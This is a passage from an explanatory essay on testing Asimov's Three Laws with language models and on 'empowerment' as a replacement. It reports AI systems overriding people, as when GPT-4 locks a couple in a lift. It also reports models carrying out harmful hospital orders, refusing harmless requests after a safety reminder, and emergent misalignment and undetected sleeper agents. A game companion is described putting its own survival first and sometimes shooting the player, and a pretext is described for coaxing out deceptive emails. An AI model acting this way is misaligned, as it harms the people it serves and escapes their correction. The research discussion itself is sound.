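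The longest constitution held up best, but it is more than 800 times as long as the Three Laws. No owner would read it, and a robot that had to process it before each decision would react more slowly. Clarke predicted that adding laws would add problems, and the researchers found some in their machine-written rules. One rule, derived from Čapek's *R.U.R.*, let a robot attack people in immediate self-defence. A model identified this loophole and amended the rule to forbid self-defence that might harm a person. This restores the priority of Asimov's First Law over his Third.

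Amendment did not always help. One round produced the table's best score on the ordinary test, 95.8%, but cut the Three Laws' score on the harder test from 70.9% to 45.0%, which is worse than guessing. Anyone who amends a constitution therefore has to test it again, including under attack.

The questions were also easier than many that a robot would face. The test left out answers on which people disagreed, which removed the cases where the laws are most ambiguous. The model had written the questions from memory, so its training data already covered the stories. It also judged one answer at a time, so the test didn't show whether it would follow the ranking of the laws when two of them conflicted.

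Later versions of the ASIMOV Benchmark are closer to what robots do. *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* introduced ASIMOV-2.0 in September 2025. ASIMOV-2.0 includes videos of accidents and asks for the last moment when someone could have prevented the injury. Leading models tended to score lower on images, video and actions than on text. *ARC* (2026), a proposal for governing robots, adds that small models running on the robot itself scored lower than large ones in a data centre. It also reports that Google released another version, ASIMOV-Agentic, with its Gemini Robotics 2 models on 30 July 2026. According to the newsletter *gemini robotics er 2 explained*, this version tests whether a model refuses unsafe commands and asks a person when it should.

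These newer tests do not seem to include new scores for the Three Laws, so Gemini 1.5 Pro's results are probably still the latest. Even a higher score on written questions would be limited evidence of how a robot would behave. *From bits to atoms* (2026), a survey of the field, points out that a single physical action can immediately change the risks, whereas a multiple-choice question stays the same whatever the model answers.

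### The couple in the lift

To show how a model might apply the laws in a less obvious case, He and colleagues told GPT-4 that it was a robot operating a lift and gave it the Three Laws. In the scenario, a previous passenger had mentioned a deadly virus and a government order for everyone to stay where they were. A couple who seemed not to know about this then got in and insisted on going to the lobby. GPT-4 locked them in the lift to keep them safe. When the researchers told it that some time had passed, it let the couple out, reasoning that holding them longer might do more harm than good.

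GPT-4 followed the ranking of the laws. It disobeyed the couple on the grounds that obedience would expose them to harm, and it released them when its estimate of the harm changed. But the laws do not specify whether locking people in a lift is itself a harm, how far to trust a stranger's account of a government order, or how many hours ahead to look, so GPT-4 settled these questions itself. Most people would probably have told the couple about the virus and let them decide.

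This was one conversation with a model from 2023, so it doesn't show how often this happens. To measure how much models differ in interpreting rules, He and colleagues took 56 principles from the constitution of Claude, Anthropic's model, and turned each into a rule about what a response must do. Five openly available models then judged whether responses in real chatbot conversations complied. For 20 of the 56 rules, at least one model disagreed with the others in more than half of the conversations. For a rule that the response must "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit", this happened in more than 85% of them.

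A single dissenter is enough to count as disagreement here, so the researchers also used a finer measure called entropy. If a share *p* of the judges say that a response complies and a share *q* say that it doesn't, the entropy in bits is

*D* = −*p* log₂ *p* − *q* log₂ *q*.

When all five judges agree, the entropy is 0. A four-to-one split gives 0.72, and a three-to-two split gives 0.97, close to the maximum of 1.

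Some of the disagreement probably comes from how the researchers adapted the rules. Under the original principles, a model chooses the better of two responses, for example the one that most opposes torture. The adapted rule requires every response to oppose torture. If somebody asks for help with a spreadsheet, a judge may reasonably decide that the answer breaks this rule, or that the rule doesn't apply. But the First Law also sets a standard for each action instead of comparing two, and its inaction clause raises the same doubt about when it applies.

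He and colleagues tested two remedies, both borrowed from how lawyers handle vague statutes. The first was to instruct the judges how to read a rule. They wrote 12 such instructions, including to read the words narrowly or to read them broadly in light of their purpose. On the five rules tested, the judges disagreed most, or nearly most, when they had no such instruction. Without one, all five models tended towards broad readings, although this varied from rule to rule. A broad reading of "harm" would favour keeping the lift doors shut, while a narrow one might limit the word to injuries the robot causes directly.

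The second remedy is to rewrite the rule. In one version, a small model proposed ten new wordings in each of up to ten rounds. A larger model then judged difficult conversations under each of the 12 reading instructions, and the researchers kept the wording that produced the least disagreement. In another version, they trained the small model to reduce disagreement while changing little of the text.

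Both versions worked well by the researchers' measure. The rule that responses must "discourage and oppose" torture was reworded to say that they must not "promote or condone" it, and average entropy fell from 0.265 to 0.027. Most of the seven people who compared the wordings saw no substantial change in meaning, but the new rule no longer requires the model to act against torture. Rewriting the First Law in the same way might help judges agree, but it would remove the inaction clause.

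Models can also agree on a wrong reading, as He and colleagues acknowledge. Five models could all answer that the couple should stay in the lift. The remedies are most useful once somebody with authority has decided what a rule should mean, because they can then help make every copy of a model interpret it that way.

### A model that judged itself by the laws

In all these tests, the models applied rules they were given as text. In *Emergent Alignment*, Kolář (2026) instead used the laws to train a model. The aim was to prevent emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on a narrow bad task, such as hacking code, starts to behave badly in unrelated conversations.

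Kolář trained Qwen3-4B, a small model with about four billion parameters, on a code-hacking task of this kind. During training, a frozen copy of the original model checked its answers against the Three Laws and labelled each one ethical, neutral or non-ethical. Each non-ethical answer triggered a second prompt for a helpful answer to the same question that complied with the laws. Kolář then used direct preference optimisation to make the compliant answer more likely and the non-ethical one less likely.

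The model therefore had two aims at once. Training reduced the sum

*L* = *L*(task) + 0.1 × *L*(laws),

where *L*(task) is low when the model does the hacking task well, and *L*(laws) is low when it prefers the good answers to the bad ones. The factor of 0.1 kept the laws from interfering with the task.

To measure how far the model had gone wrong, Kolář asked it 24 harmless questions 100 times each and had a larger Qwen model score the answers out of 100. Over five runs, the model averaged 91 with his method and 85 without it. His version of Constitutional AI scored 87, and the best of the other methods he tried scored 90. The self-check lengthened training by about 3%. It also repaired models that had already gone wrong.

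Kolář then replaced the Three Laws with other prompts. One added the Zeroth Law, another asked whether an answer was in keeping with the teachings of Jesus, and a third asked whether a reasonable, law-abiding person would give it. The scores barely changed, and he concluded that the question had a negligible effect.

These prompts have little in common except that each describes a widely accepted standard of good behaviour. Most likely, the frozen model could already tell good answers from bad ones, and each text prompted it to use this ability. This fits the result from *SciFi-Benchmark*, where a vague sentence about humanity did as well as the Three Laws as long as nobody had tampered with the model's idea of good. If so, Asimov's wording had very little effect, and the model's answers may have conformed to the laws without being guided by them.

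The questions may also have been too easy to reveal differences between the prompts. Asimov, Jesus and a reasonable person would all object to a model that recommends violence in answer to a harmless question, but their standards would give different results in other cases. Suppose a man orders his robot car to drive through a red light on an empty road at night. A reasonable, law-abiding person would refuse, but the Second Law would require a robot to obey if it was certain nobody would be harmed. A better test would use cases like this. It would also include the Three Laws in the wrong order, to check whether the ranking affects the model's answers.

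The difference between 91 and 85 is also hard to interpret. Kolář found that the judge gave 85 or 90 to answers it disagreed with but that no person would call misaligned. An average of 85 could therefore come from a few terrible answers or many unobjectionable ones. The study has a single author, its main results come from one small model, and the judge belongs to the same family as the model it judged, so the two may share blind spots.

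The self-check also failed to detect "sleeper agents" until their bad behaviour began. These are models trained to behave normally until a trigger sets off bad behaviour. The self-check did not stop Qwen from learning to hack code, either. Kolář presents this as an advantage because it shows that his method does not make a model worse at its task, but a robot built to obey the First Law ought to get worse at a task that harms people.

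### Priorities that run in circles

A prompt that contains the Three Laws also contains their ranking, but the model may not follow it. *Are Dilemmas and Conflicts in LLM Alignment Solvable?* (Tang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) represents a model's actual priorities as a diagram. Each value or instruction is a point, and an arrow runs from one point to another if the model favours the first when the two conflict. The arrows may form a circle rather than a chain like Asimov's, with the model favouring one value over a second, the second over a third, and the third over the first.

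Suppose a model runs a care robot for an elderly woman who has had a minor fall and doesn't want her son to know. The model might rank her privacy above her son's request for news, his request above a precaution such as calling a doctor, and the precaution above her privacy. Each choice sounds reasonable alone, but when all three conflict, the choices form a circle, as they did for the robot that ignored small differences in risk. That robot's programmer could replace the rule that caused the circle, but nobody wrote down the care robot's priorities, so its developers would have to discover the circle by testing.

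A model's priorities can also reverse with the context. It may put creativity above accuracy for a novelist and do the reverse for a researcher. People often want this, but it also lets them manipulate the model. In an example from Tang and colleagues, someone who claims to be a journalist asks for a deceptive email that will trick an employee into handing over evidence of toxic dumping. A model that refuses other requests for such emails might write this one for the sake of justice. Under the Three Laws, the supposed journalist could also appeal to the inaction clause, which forbids the model from letting the dumping make people ill.

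Tang and colleagues suggest that a model should check such a story against trusted sources and refuse if it finds no sign of the scandal. This would expose many lies, but a lack of news reports proves little when the alleged dumping is secret. Their argument is also purely conceptual. They explain how a model's priorities could form a circle, but did not measure whether any existing model's priorities do.

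### Seventy-two models in a hospital room

*Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (Nakao and Takemoto, 2026) tested how 72 models respond to harmful orders when they control a simulated medical robot. Each model received a description of a hospital room with three patients, a nurse and a visitor, and a list of 11 actions the robot could take. It then received one of 270 harmful instructions, such as pushing a patient out of bed or ignoring an emergency alarm. Another model, GPT-5.4, judged the responses.

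The standard was the American Medical Association's principles of medical ethics, not the Three Laws, though the two would agree in many cases. The First Law forbids a robot to push a patient out of bed or, under its inaction clause, to ignore the alarm. But the instructions also included showing a patient's records on the room's television and taking drugs from a medication cart. Under the Second Law, a robot would have to obey these orders unless it expected someone to be harmed.

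On average, the models violated medical ethics in response to 54.4% of the instructions, with rates ranging from 6.3% for the best model to 98.1% for the worst. Newer models were safer. Among open models, which anyone can run, larger ones were also safer. Open models had a median violation rate of 72.8%, compared with 23.7% for proprietary models. Models were more likely to comply with orders that sounded plausible, such as adjusting a medical device, than with openly destructive ones.

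One of these plausible orders was to increase the oxygen supply from a life-support machine immediately. This might injure or save the patient, depending on who gives the order and why. A model that understands the word "harm" still has to know, or ask, whether a doctor approved the change before it can decide whether to obey.

Nakao and Takemoto also tried adding a reminder to the prompt that the model should be responsible and avoid harmful content. Across the 17 models with violation rates above 80%, the average rate fell only from 90.1% to 84.6%. They did not test the Three Laws, which are more specific and might have worked better. Still, the small drop suggests that a few sentences in a prompt can't be relied on to correct a model that obeys almost any request after training.

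The reminder could also do damage. It raised one small medical model's refusal rate on harmless comparison instructions from 7.0% to 96.3%, and the model's violation rate on harmful instructions was still above 70%. A robot run by this model would fail to bring patients what they needed, which the inaction clause forbids, and would still carry out most orders to hurt them.

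## What is empowerment, and how is it calculated?

Empowerment is a number that a program can calculate from a robot's sensors, its possible actions and a prediction of what those actions would do, so it doesn't require a language model to interpret words, as a constitution does. Three computer scientists at the University of Hertfordshire introduced it in 2005, and one of them, Polani, later proposed with Salge that it could replace the Three Laws.

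In *Empowerment* (2005), Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv were looking for a general measure of how good a situation is for an animal or machine, whatever its body or task, rather than for a way to make machines safe. They noticed that nearby sugar gives a bacterium more options, as rank does for a chimpanzee and money in the bank does for a person. In *Empowerment*, an introduction to the subject, Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013) ask whether it is better to own a corkscrew than not, and most people would say yes even if they had no bottle to open.

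### Actions as messages

An agent's control depends on the effects of its actions, not just their number. A hundred buttons that all ring the same bell give no more choice than one, and a button with random effects gives no control. *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered* (Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, 2005) therefore borrows a measure from Claude Shannon's theory of communication, in which a sender puts a signal into a channel and a receiver gets a possibly distorted version. The channel's capacity is the largest amount of information, in bits, that the received signal can carry on average about the one sent.

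Empowerment treats the agent as both sender and receiver. Its actions are the signal sent, the world is the channel, and its later perceptions are the signal received. If the action can be inferred from the later perception, it made a difference that the agent can detect.

When the world is in state *r*, the agent's empowerment is

*E*(*r*) = max *I*(*A*; *S*), taken over all *p*(*a*),

where *I*(*A*; *S*) = *H*(*S*) − *H*(*S*|*A*).

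Here *A* is the agent's action, or a sequence of actions, and *S* is what it perceives afterwards. *H* is entropy, the measure of uncertainty that He and colleagues used for disagreement between judges. *H*(*S*) is the uncertainty about what the agent will perceive when its action is unknown, and *H*(*S*|*A*) is the uncertainty that remains when the action is known. The difference, called mutual information, is large only if different actions lead to different results and each action's result is predictable.

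The remaining part of the formula, *p*(*a*), is the probability of each action, and "max" means the calculation uses whichever probabilities produce the most mutual information. Jung, Polani and Stone (2012) show why this matters in *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems*. Suppose 99 of an agent's 100 actions have the same result and one has a different result. If the agent chose evenly among all 100, the mutual information would be about 0.08 bits. If it chose the odd one half the time, the mutual information would be 1 bit, the correct value for two distinguishable outcomes.

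### A robot on a grid

Suppose a robot stands on a floor divided into square cells. At each step it can stay put or move one cell north, south, east or west, and its sensor detects which cell it is in. If nothing is random, knowing the action removes all uncertainty, so *H*(*S*|*A*) is 0. *H*(*S*) is largest when the robot is equally likely to end up in any of the cells it can reach, so its empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of those cells.

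| Robot's situation | One step | Two steps |
|---|---|---|
| In the open | log₂ 5 = 2.32 bits | log₂ 13 = 3.70 bits |
| Against a wall | log₂ 4 = 2.00 bits | log₂ 9 = 3.17 bits |
| In a corner | log₂ 3 = 1.58 bits | log₂ 6 = 2.58 bits |
| Broken | log₂ 1 = 0 bits | log₂ 1 = 0 bits |

In the open there are 25 two-step sequences but only 13 reachable cells, because some sequences end in the same cell, such as north then east and east then north. A broken robot stays in the same cell whatever command it receives, so its empowerment is 0. Klyubin and colleagues treat death the same way, as a state in which every action has the same effect. A designer therefore doesn't need to add a separate penalty for destruction.

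Klyubin and colleagues also calculated empowerment for every cell of a ten-by-ten maze. Over five steps, it ranged from 3.46 bits (11 reachable cells) to 5.52 bits (46 cells). Over ten steps, the cells with the highest empowerment tended to have the shortest average distance to the rest of the maze, although the calculation covered only ten moves.

Noise lowers empowerment. Suppose a robot can only turn left or right, and one time in ten it turns the wrong way. If it chooses each direction half the time, it ends up facing each way half the time, so *H*(*S*) is 1 bit. The uncertainty that remains once the choice is known is

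*H*(*S*|*A*) = −0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1 = 0.47 bits,

which leaves an empowerment of 0.53 bits. One error in ten costs the robot almost half its control by this measure. If it turned the wrong way half the time, its empowerment would be 0. If it *always* turned the wrong way, its empowerment would return to 1 bit, because a perfectly reversed control is as informative as a normal one.

### How the number drives behaviour

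To act on empowerment, the robot predicts the state each available action would lead to, calculates its empowerment in that state and takes the action that leads to the highest value. If an action could lead to several states, the robot averages its empowerment across them.

Suppose a robot that looks two steps ahead starts in the corner of a large room, where its empowerment is 2.58 bits. One cell along the wall the value is 3.00, so it moves there. It then steps away from the wall (3.46) and continues through a cell with a value of 3.58 to one with a value of 3.70. After these four moves, two empty cells separate it from each of the two nearest walls. No neighbouring cell has a higher value, so it has no reason to go further.

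The robot reaches the open floor without being told to avoid walls. It doesn't have to use the options it gains there. The robot uses the probabilities *p*(*a*) only to calculate a state's value, not to choose its real actions.

Salge and Polani illustrate the difference with a cliff. An agent may prefer a place where it could jump off, because jumping gives it one more option, but it won't jump if it expects the fall to break it. On the grid, a cell at the edge of a cliff has a one-step empowerment of log₂ 5 = 2.32 bits, more than the 2.00 bits of a cell beside a wall, because falling counts as a fifth outcome. The cell at the bottom, where the robot would be broken, has an empowerment of 0.

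Noise makes the robot keep away from the edge. If the ground there gives way one time in ten, the robot's expected empowerment after moving to the edge is at most 0.9 × 2.32 = 2.09 bits. Its empowerment in a cell further back is still 2.32 bits, so it stays there. It keeps its distance only if it can predict both that the ground may crumble and how a fall would affect it.

### What the designer must supply

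The robot makes these predictions with a forward model, which gives the probability of each later perception after each action. The model only has to cover what the robot could do from where it is now, so it can be much smaller than a complete model of the world. But errors in the model cause errors in the calculated empowerment. *Active Inference* (2026) distinguishes objective empowerment, the control an agent could really have, from subjective empowerment, the control it believes it has. A robot that wrongly believes a locked door is open will overestimate its empowerment in that room.

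If a robot knows little about a place, the empowerment calculation gives that place a low value because it treats the robot's ignorance like noise. Salge and colleagues regard how to tell the two apart as an open question. When Jung and colleagues had an agent learn its own model, they raised the value of actions with uncertain results so that the agent would try them. This is harmless for a simulated pendulum, but it could encourage a real robot to try something dangerous, such as an unfamiliar staircase.

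The designer also has to choose the time horizon, which is how many steps ahead the robot looks when it calculates empowerment. In the middle of a locked room three cells wide, one-step empowerment is 2.32 bits, the same as in the open. Two-step empowerment is lower in the room than in the open, because the robot can reach only 9 cells (3.17 bits) instead of 13.

A short horizon can also hide harm that takes effect later. In *How to Build a Robot That Wants to Change the World*, a 2017 Quanta Magazine interview, Salge describes a computer-game companion that looked two or three steps ahead and tried to maintain the player's empowerment as well as its own. A player with ten health points could lose eight or nine and still do everything as before, so the loss did not lower the player's calculated empowerment, and the companion occasionally shot the player. Salge's team fixed this by making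 lost health reduce what the player could do. He thought a much longer horizon would also have worked.

If the horizon is too long, empowerment can't distinguish one place from another. In the maze of 100 cells, a robot that looked 100 steps ahead could reach every cell from every other, so each would have an empowerment of log₂ 100 = 6.64 bits. Salge and colleagues call this the "Tragedy of the Greek Gods", because an all-powerful agent has no reason to prefer any particular place.

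Most of these calculations also assume that the agent chooses its sequence of actions in advance. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) instead lets each action depend on what has happened so far. An agent that can correct a mistake partway through may have more control, but its empowerment is harder to calculate.

Finally, the designer chooses which perceptions count. Klyubin and colleagues put a box on an open grid and calculated empowerment over five steps. Without the box, the robot could reach 61 cells, so its empowerment was 5.93 bits. When it could push the box and sense where the box was, its empowerment rose to as much as 7.79 bits near the box, because each combination of robot and box positions counted as a separate outcome. When it could push the box but not sense it, its empowerment was 5.93 bits everywhere,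 the same as without the box. A fixed box slightly lowered empowerment in nearby cells, whether or not the robot could sense it, because it blocked the way.

Empowerment is less neutral than its formula suggests, because it depends on which parts of the future state are counted. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) makes this choice explicit with a "sensor" that selects the parts an agent seeks to control. If a household robot's sensor left out the ornaments on a shelf, knocking them off would not lower its empowerment. Including everything doesn't solve the problem. If the robot could sense a full record of its own past actions, every sequence of actions would lead to a different sensed state, so its empowerment would be the same everywhere.

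### The cost of the calculation

When outcomes are random, a program cannot simply count the states within reach. If there are finitely many actions and perceptions, it can use the Blahut-Arimoto algorithm, which two information theorists published independently in 1972:

1. Give every action the same probability.
2. For each action, measure how far its results differ from the average results of all the actions.
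3. Raise the probability of actions with distinctive results, lower the others, and rescale so that the probabilities add up to 1.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the estimate of empowerment stops changing.

One round is enough for the 100 actions of which 99 are equivalent. The odd action's result has a probability of 0.01, so the algorithm multiplies that action's probability by 1/0.01 and gets 1. The other 99 have a combined probability of 0.99, which it multiplies by 1/0.99, also getting 1. After rescaling, the odd action has half the probability and the other 99 share the rest. When results are noisy, the algorithm usually needs more rounds.

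Most of the computation comes from the number of action sequences, which grows exponentially with their length. With five actions, there are 125 sequences of three steps but nearly ten million of ten steps. In Jung and colleagues' method, the work in each round grows with the square of that number, so going from three steps to ten multiplies it by about six billion. One remedy is to keep only the few sequences that contribute most and build longer ones from them.

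Positions and speeds in the real world vary continuously. Without noise, a robot that could set its position to any real number could encode unlimited information in the digits, so its empowerment would be infinite. A designer therefore has to assume some noise or limited precision.

Rounding positions to whole numbers makes the calculated empowerment finite but can distort it. Suppose a robot can move 0.2 metres left or right. From 1.0 metres it reaches 0.8 or 1.2, which both round to 1, so its empowerment is 0. From 1.5 metres it reaches 1.3 or 1.7, which round to 1 and 2, so it seems to have 1 bit of empowerment, although the floor is the same in both places.

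Jung and colleagues avoid such boundaries by adding random noise to each predicted result and drawing samples. Salge and colleagues describe a faster method, which assumes that small changes in an action produce proportional changes in the result. Other researchers have trained neural networks to estimate the value because channel capacity is, according to *Experimental Evidence that Empowerment May Drive Exploration in Sparse-Reward Environments* (2021), "notoriously expensive to compute". In 2017 Salge said the amount of computation required was the main reason his team had not yet applied its work with human partners to a real robot.

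### Balancing without a goal

Some early evidence that empowerment can produce useful behaviour came from balancing problems, which control engineers use to test their methods. *Keep Your Options Open* (Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, 2008) applied it to a pole hinged to a moving cart. Jung and colleagues then simulated three harder machines. In the main tests, the program had a model of how each machine moved, and its only goal was to increase its empowerment.

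The first was a pendulum with a motor too weak to lift it directly. Looking three steps ahead, the program swung the pendulum back and forth to build up speed, brought it upright and kept it there. It behaved almost identically to a program that Jung and colleagues had told to bring the pendulum upright as quickly as possible. An upright pendulum is easy to tip either way, so small pushes can lead to very different positions.

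The second machine was a bicycle that counted as fallen once it leaned more than 12 degrees. After a fall, no action had any effect, so empowerment was 0. The program kept the bicycle up for the full 20 seconds from a wide range of starting positions, and many of its failures began in positions from which no rider could have recovered. Because of a sampling error, it also failed from one position but succeeded from its mirror image. With more samples, it could balance the bicycle from both.

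The third was a two-part gymnast on a high bar, with a motor only at the hips. Looking five steps ahead, the program swung the gymnast up into a handstand and held it there. For this test, Jung and colleagues supplied part of the solution by adding a "balance" action from a conventional controller designed for the handstand, but the program worked out when to use it.

The designers also set the time horizon and the amount of noise separately for each machine, by trial and error. Jung and colleagues acknowledge that all three problems belong to a class that should suit empowerment, where the aim is to keep a system out of states it can't escape. Empowerment would have done badly on a task that required the pendulum to hang still.

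Whether the program swings the pendulum upright depends on the motor's strength. Salge and colleagues report that when the motor was strong enough, the program left the pendulum hanging. A weak motor has much influence only when the pendulum is upright, but a strong one can move it anywhere from the hanging position.

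## How does empowerment stand in for each of the three laws?

Salge and Polani replace the Three Laws with three amounts of empowerment, which differ in who acts and who perceives.

| Quantity | Whose actions? | Whose later perceptions? | Stands in for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot empowerment | The robot's | The robot's | Third Law |
| Human empowerment | The person's | The person's | First Law |
| Transfer empowerment | The person's | The robot's | Second Law |

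In each case the robot chooses its own actions to raise the number, even when the number measures a person's influence.

Salge and Polani want to capture the intuitions that make people agree with the laws, but they do not expect a robot to do exactly what the laws would require. They say the result is not a complete account of ethical behaviour. The robot's job comes first, but the robot could use the three quantities to choose between two equally good routes for delivering a crate, or fall back on them in a situation that nobody planned for. The quantities could also be a better alternative to an emergency stop, which is dangerous if the robot is physically supporting a patient.

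### Robot empowerment for the Third Law

A broken robot has an empowerment of 0, so a robot that keeps its empowerment high will avoid damage it can foresee. It will also avoid places where it has little room to act. Salge and Polani describe a 2013 experiment in which a real robot followed a person around a room full of obstacles. Engineers had directly programmed it to follow the person, but it also used a floor map to calculate its empowerment at each position. It kept away from walls and would not enter a narrow passage between it and the person.

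The robot's empowerment map left out the person's behaviour, so Salge and Polani simulated a simpler version that included it. In the simulation, a safety system switched the robot off whenever it came too close to the person, so its empowerment there was 0. The program considered 2,000 random paths that the person might take over the next three steps. If those paths led in every direction, the robot lost some empowerment over a wide area, because it could not predict where it would be switched off. If the program predicted that the person would walk towards one corner, the danger area moved that way and its edge became sharper. The robot could then stay close behind the person without losing much empowerment.

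### Human empowerment for the First Law

In the second simulation, a laser beam stops a person from crossing a room. The beam does not harm the robot, which can block it with its body. When the person is next to the beam, human empowerment is highest if the robot stands in the beam near its source, because the person can then walk past. A robot that raises human empowerment therefore moves there, although its program contains no rule about lasers.

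In the grid from the previous section, the benefit of blocking the beam depends on where the person stands. A beam right beside the person acts like a wall and leaves 9 cells within two steps, or 3.17 bits. Once the robot blocks the beam, the person can reach 13 cells, or 3.70 bits. If the person is three cells from the beam, they can reach 13 cells either way, so the robot gains nothing by blocking it. The robot also avoids standing right next to the person, where it would be in the way.

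The same calculation covers both halves of the First Law. Human empowerment drops by the same amount whether the robot breaks somebody's leg or lets them break it on the stairs, so the inaction clause needs no separate rule. Winfield and colleagues had to give their robot a danger score for falling into a hole. A robot that used human empowerment could do without that score, but its forward model would have to include how a fall affects a person's ability to move.

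The robot would also need to recognise people and know what they can do and perceive. If its model assumed that everyone can climb stairs, it would have no reason to clear a ramp for someone in a wheelchair. Salge and Polani accept that this is a hard problem, but argue that a rough model of human abilities, once a designer has supplied it, will work in a wide range of situations.

### Transfer empowerment for the Second Law

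Neither human empowerment nor the robot's own empowerment keeps a robot available to help people. A robot on the far side of a building has no effect on human empowerment, and its own empowerment may be higher where nobody gets in its way. Salge and Polani add transfer empowerment to stop the robot from moving away from people.

They illustrate it with two simulations in which the robot perceives only its own position. The first uses the safety shutdown again. Just outside the shutdown distance, a person can stop the robot by stepping towards it or let it carry on by stepping away. The person's choice affects where the robot ends up, so transfer empowerment is slightly higher in a ring around the person. In the second simulation, the robot copies the person's movements whenever it can see them. Transfer empowerment is high wherever the robot can see the person from outside the shutdown distance,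 even across the room. Salge and Polani call this "operational proximity", because the robot stays where the person can influence it.

A designer could instead measure the robot's influence on what the person perceives, which would also keep the robot close. Salge and Polani argue against this because influence depends partly on how reliably the other party reacts. The robot can increase the person's influence on it by responding more consistently. For the robot's influence to increase in the same way, the person would have to respond more consistently to the robot, and people should not have to do that.

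The second reason is that two agents cannot both have full control of the same thing. In the ring around the person, the human gains control over the robot's position and the robot loses it. The reverse measure could reward a robot for taking control away from people.

This also means robot empowerment and transfer empowerment pull in opposite directions in the ring. A robot that adds the two may settle at some distance from the person, much as Speedy did from the selenium pool.

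### A companion in a dungeon

Guckelsberger, Salge and Colton (2016), in *Intrinsically Motivated General Companion NPCs via Coupled Empowerment Maximisation*, had already combined three such quantities in a simple computer game. A player, a computer-controlled companion and some enemies take turns to move, shoot or wait. The companion does not know what the player is trying to achieve. It looks two moves ahead and picks the action with the highest expected value of

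0.5 × player's empowerment + 0.3 × transfer empowerment + 0.2 × its own empowerment.

The transfer term runs from the companion to the player, the direction Salge and Polani advised against a year later. The researchers found the weights by trial and error.

Each term visibly changed the companion's behaviour. Guided only by its own empowerment, the companion would stay in the middle of a room and avoid a narrow corridor. It followed the player through the corridor when the transfer term had a weight of at least 0.3. The term for the player's empowerment kept it out of the player's path, so it preferred the squares diagonal to the player. When an enemy was about to kill the player, the companion shot the enemy.

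In the hardest scene, enemies threaten both the player and the companion, and the companion must choose which threat to deal with first. The weighted sum settles the choice. As an invented example, suppose the player and the companion have 4 bits of empowerment each, transfer empowerment is 2 bits, and an injury reduces the player's empowerment by half a bit. If either character dies, that character's empowerment and the transfer term both fall to 0.

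| If the companion does not help at once | Score for saving itself | Score for saving the player |
|---|---|---|
| The player is injured | 0.5 × 3.5 + 0.3 × 2 + 0.2 × 4 = 3.15 | 0.5 × 4 = 2.00 |
| The player dies | 0.2 × 4 = 0.80 | 0.5 × 4 = 2.00 |

The companion in the game behaved the same way. When the player could survive a shot, the companion saved itself first, then killed the player's attacker and finally the enemy that was still chasing it. When the player had only one health point left, the companion died to save the player.

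The companion therefore follows Asimov's ordering of the laws when the player would die, but not when the player would only be injured. Under the First Law, it should have sacrificed itself to spare the player any harm. Guckelsberger and colleagues defend the companion's choice to preserve itself by arguing that it owes it to the player to stay alive and give long-term support.

They also suggest that a designer could replace the weights with a strict ranking, because the weights might not suit another game. That would restore Asimov's order, but it would also bring back the problem with tiny differences that led Salge and Polani to reject such a ranking.

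The evidence for the companion is thin. Guckelsberger and colleagues judged it by watching it in scenes they had designed, and left for future work the question of whether people enjoy playing with it. They also changed the calculation twice after it produced bad behaviour. The method does not guarantee friendly behaviour either, since *New And Surprising Ways To Be Mean* (2018) uses it to create enemies that raise their own empowerment and lower the player's.

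### Where the behaviour departs from the laws

Robot empowerment can make a robot avoid people who pose no danger to it. An unpredictable person makes the results of the robot's own actions less certain, which lowers its empowerment just as noise does. A robot guided by its empowerment alone therefore has a reason to leave a kitchen where a toddler is running about, even though the toddler might need help. The Third Law would give it a reason to leave only if the toddler threatened its existence.

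The dungeon companion had a similar fault. It treated all the player's possible actions as equally likely, including shooting the companion, so it tended to stay out of the player's line of fire. Guckelsberger and colleagues corrected this by making the companion ignore any player action that would probably kill it, an assumption they call trust. Salge and Polani think the same assumption would let a real robot concentrate on actual threats. They also suggest that robots, like young animals, may need a period of socialisation in which they learn to predict the people around them. Until then, a robot may avoid people because it does not understand them.

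Human empowerment does not account for harm that takes effect beyond the time horizon. Salge and Polani expect it to work for immediate dangers, such as a bullet or a fall into a pit. They contrast these with environmental laws, which aim to prevent damage much later by restricting what people may do now. They reply that the formula allows any horizon, although calculating empowerment over a long one will require better methods.

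A short horizon can also keep the robot from interfering with people's risky choices. To a robot that looks a few minutes ahead, taking away somebody's cigarettes only removes an option, so it doesn't take them. The robots in "With Folded Hands" guarded people from every risk and left them nothing to do, which would count as a loss of human empowerment. With a horizon of forty years, however, the robot might calculate that a healthy old age offers more options than a lifetime of smoking, which would give it a reason to interfere.

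Pain is a more serious omission. If a robot pinches someone who can still do everything they could do before, their empowerment stays the same. The dungeon companion at first overlooked injuries for the same reason, and protected the player only if it looked more moves ahead than the player had health points. The fix was to make injuries limit what the player can do, so that at half health, half of their actions fail. A healthy player who can step in four directions or wait has 2.32 bits of empowerment one move ahead. If each step fails half the time and leaves the player in place, this drops to 1 bit, so the companion has a reason to prevent the injury.

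That repair works in a game because the designer decides what an injury does, but a real pinch leaves a person's abilities intact. Salge and Polani don't reply to this directly, though they point out that the designer's choice of human senses determines which abilities the robot will protect. Adding pain to those senses would not solve the problem, because empowerment measures how much control people have over what they perceive, not whether they like it. Salge and Polani also cite research in which people with little control over a task became frustrated and performed worse. This connects empowerment with one kind of distress, but a robot could still hurt somebody's feelings without reducing that person's empowerment.

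Transfer empowerment rewards a robot for responding consistently to people, whether or not it understands them, whereas Asimov's robots have to work out what an order means. If a person can make five different moves and the robot copies each one, transfer empowerment is log₂ 5 = 2.32 bits. The value is the same if the robot always moves in the opposite direction.

Salge and Polani reply that people can learn how a consistent robot reacts and then use their own movements as commands. If the robot always backs away when somebody raises a hand, a raised hand becomes an order to back away. This gives people control, but they, rather than the robot, have to do the work of understanding. A visitor who has never seen the robot before would not know how to tell it to fetch a doctor.

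The choice of sensors matters here too. If the robot's microphone counts as a sensor, a person changes what the robot perceives just by talking, so the robot could score well by staying within earshot and ignoring every word. The simulations avoid this because they count only the robot's position. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) predicts that a robot will follow instructions when doing so increases a different measure, people's ability to reach a wide variety of goals.

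### Assistants that do not guess goals

Later researchers have mostly tested human empowerment by itself, as a way for a machine to help someone whose goal it does not know. The usual approach is instead to infer the goal from the person's actions, which can go badly wrong if the guess is mistaken.

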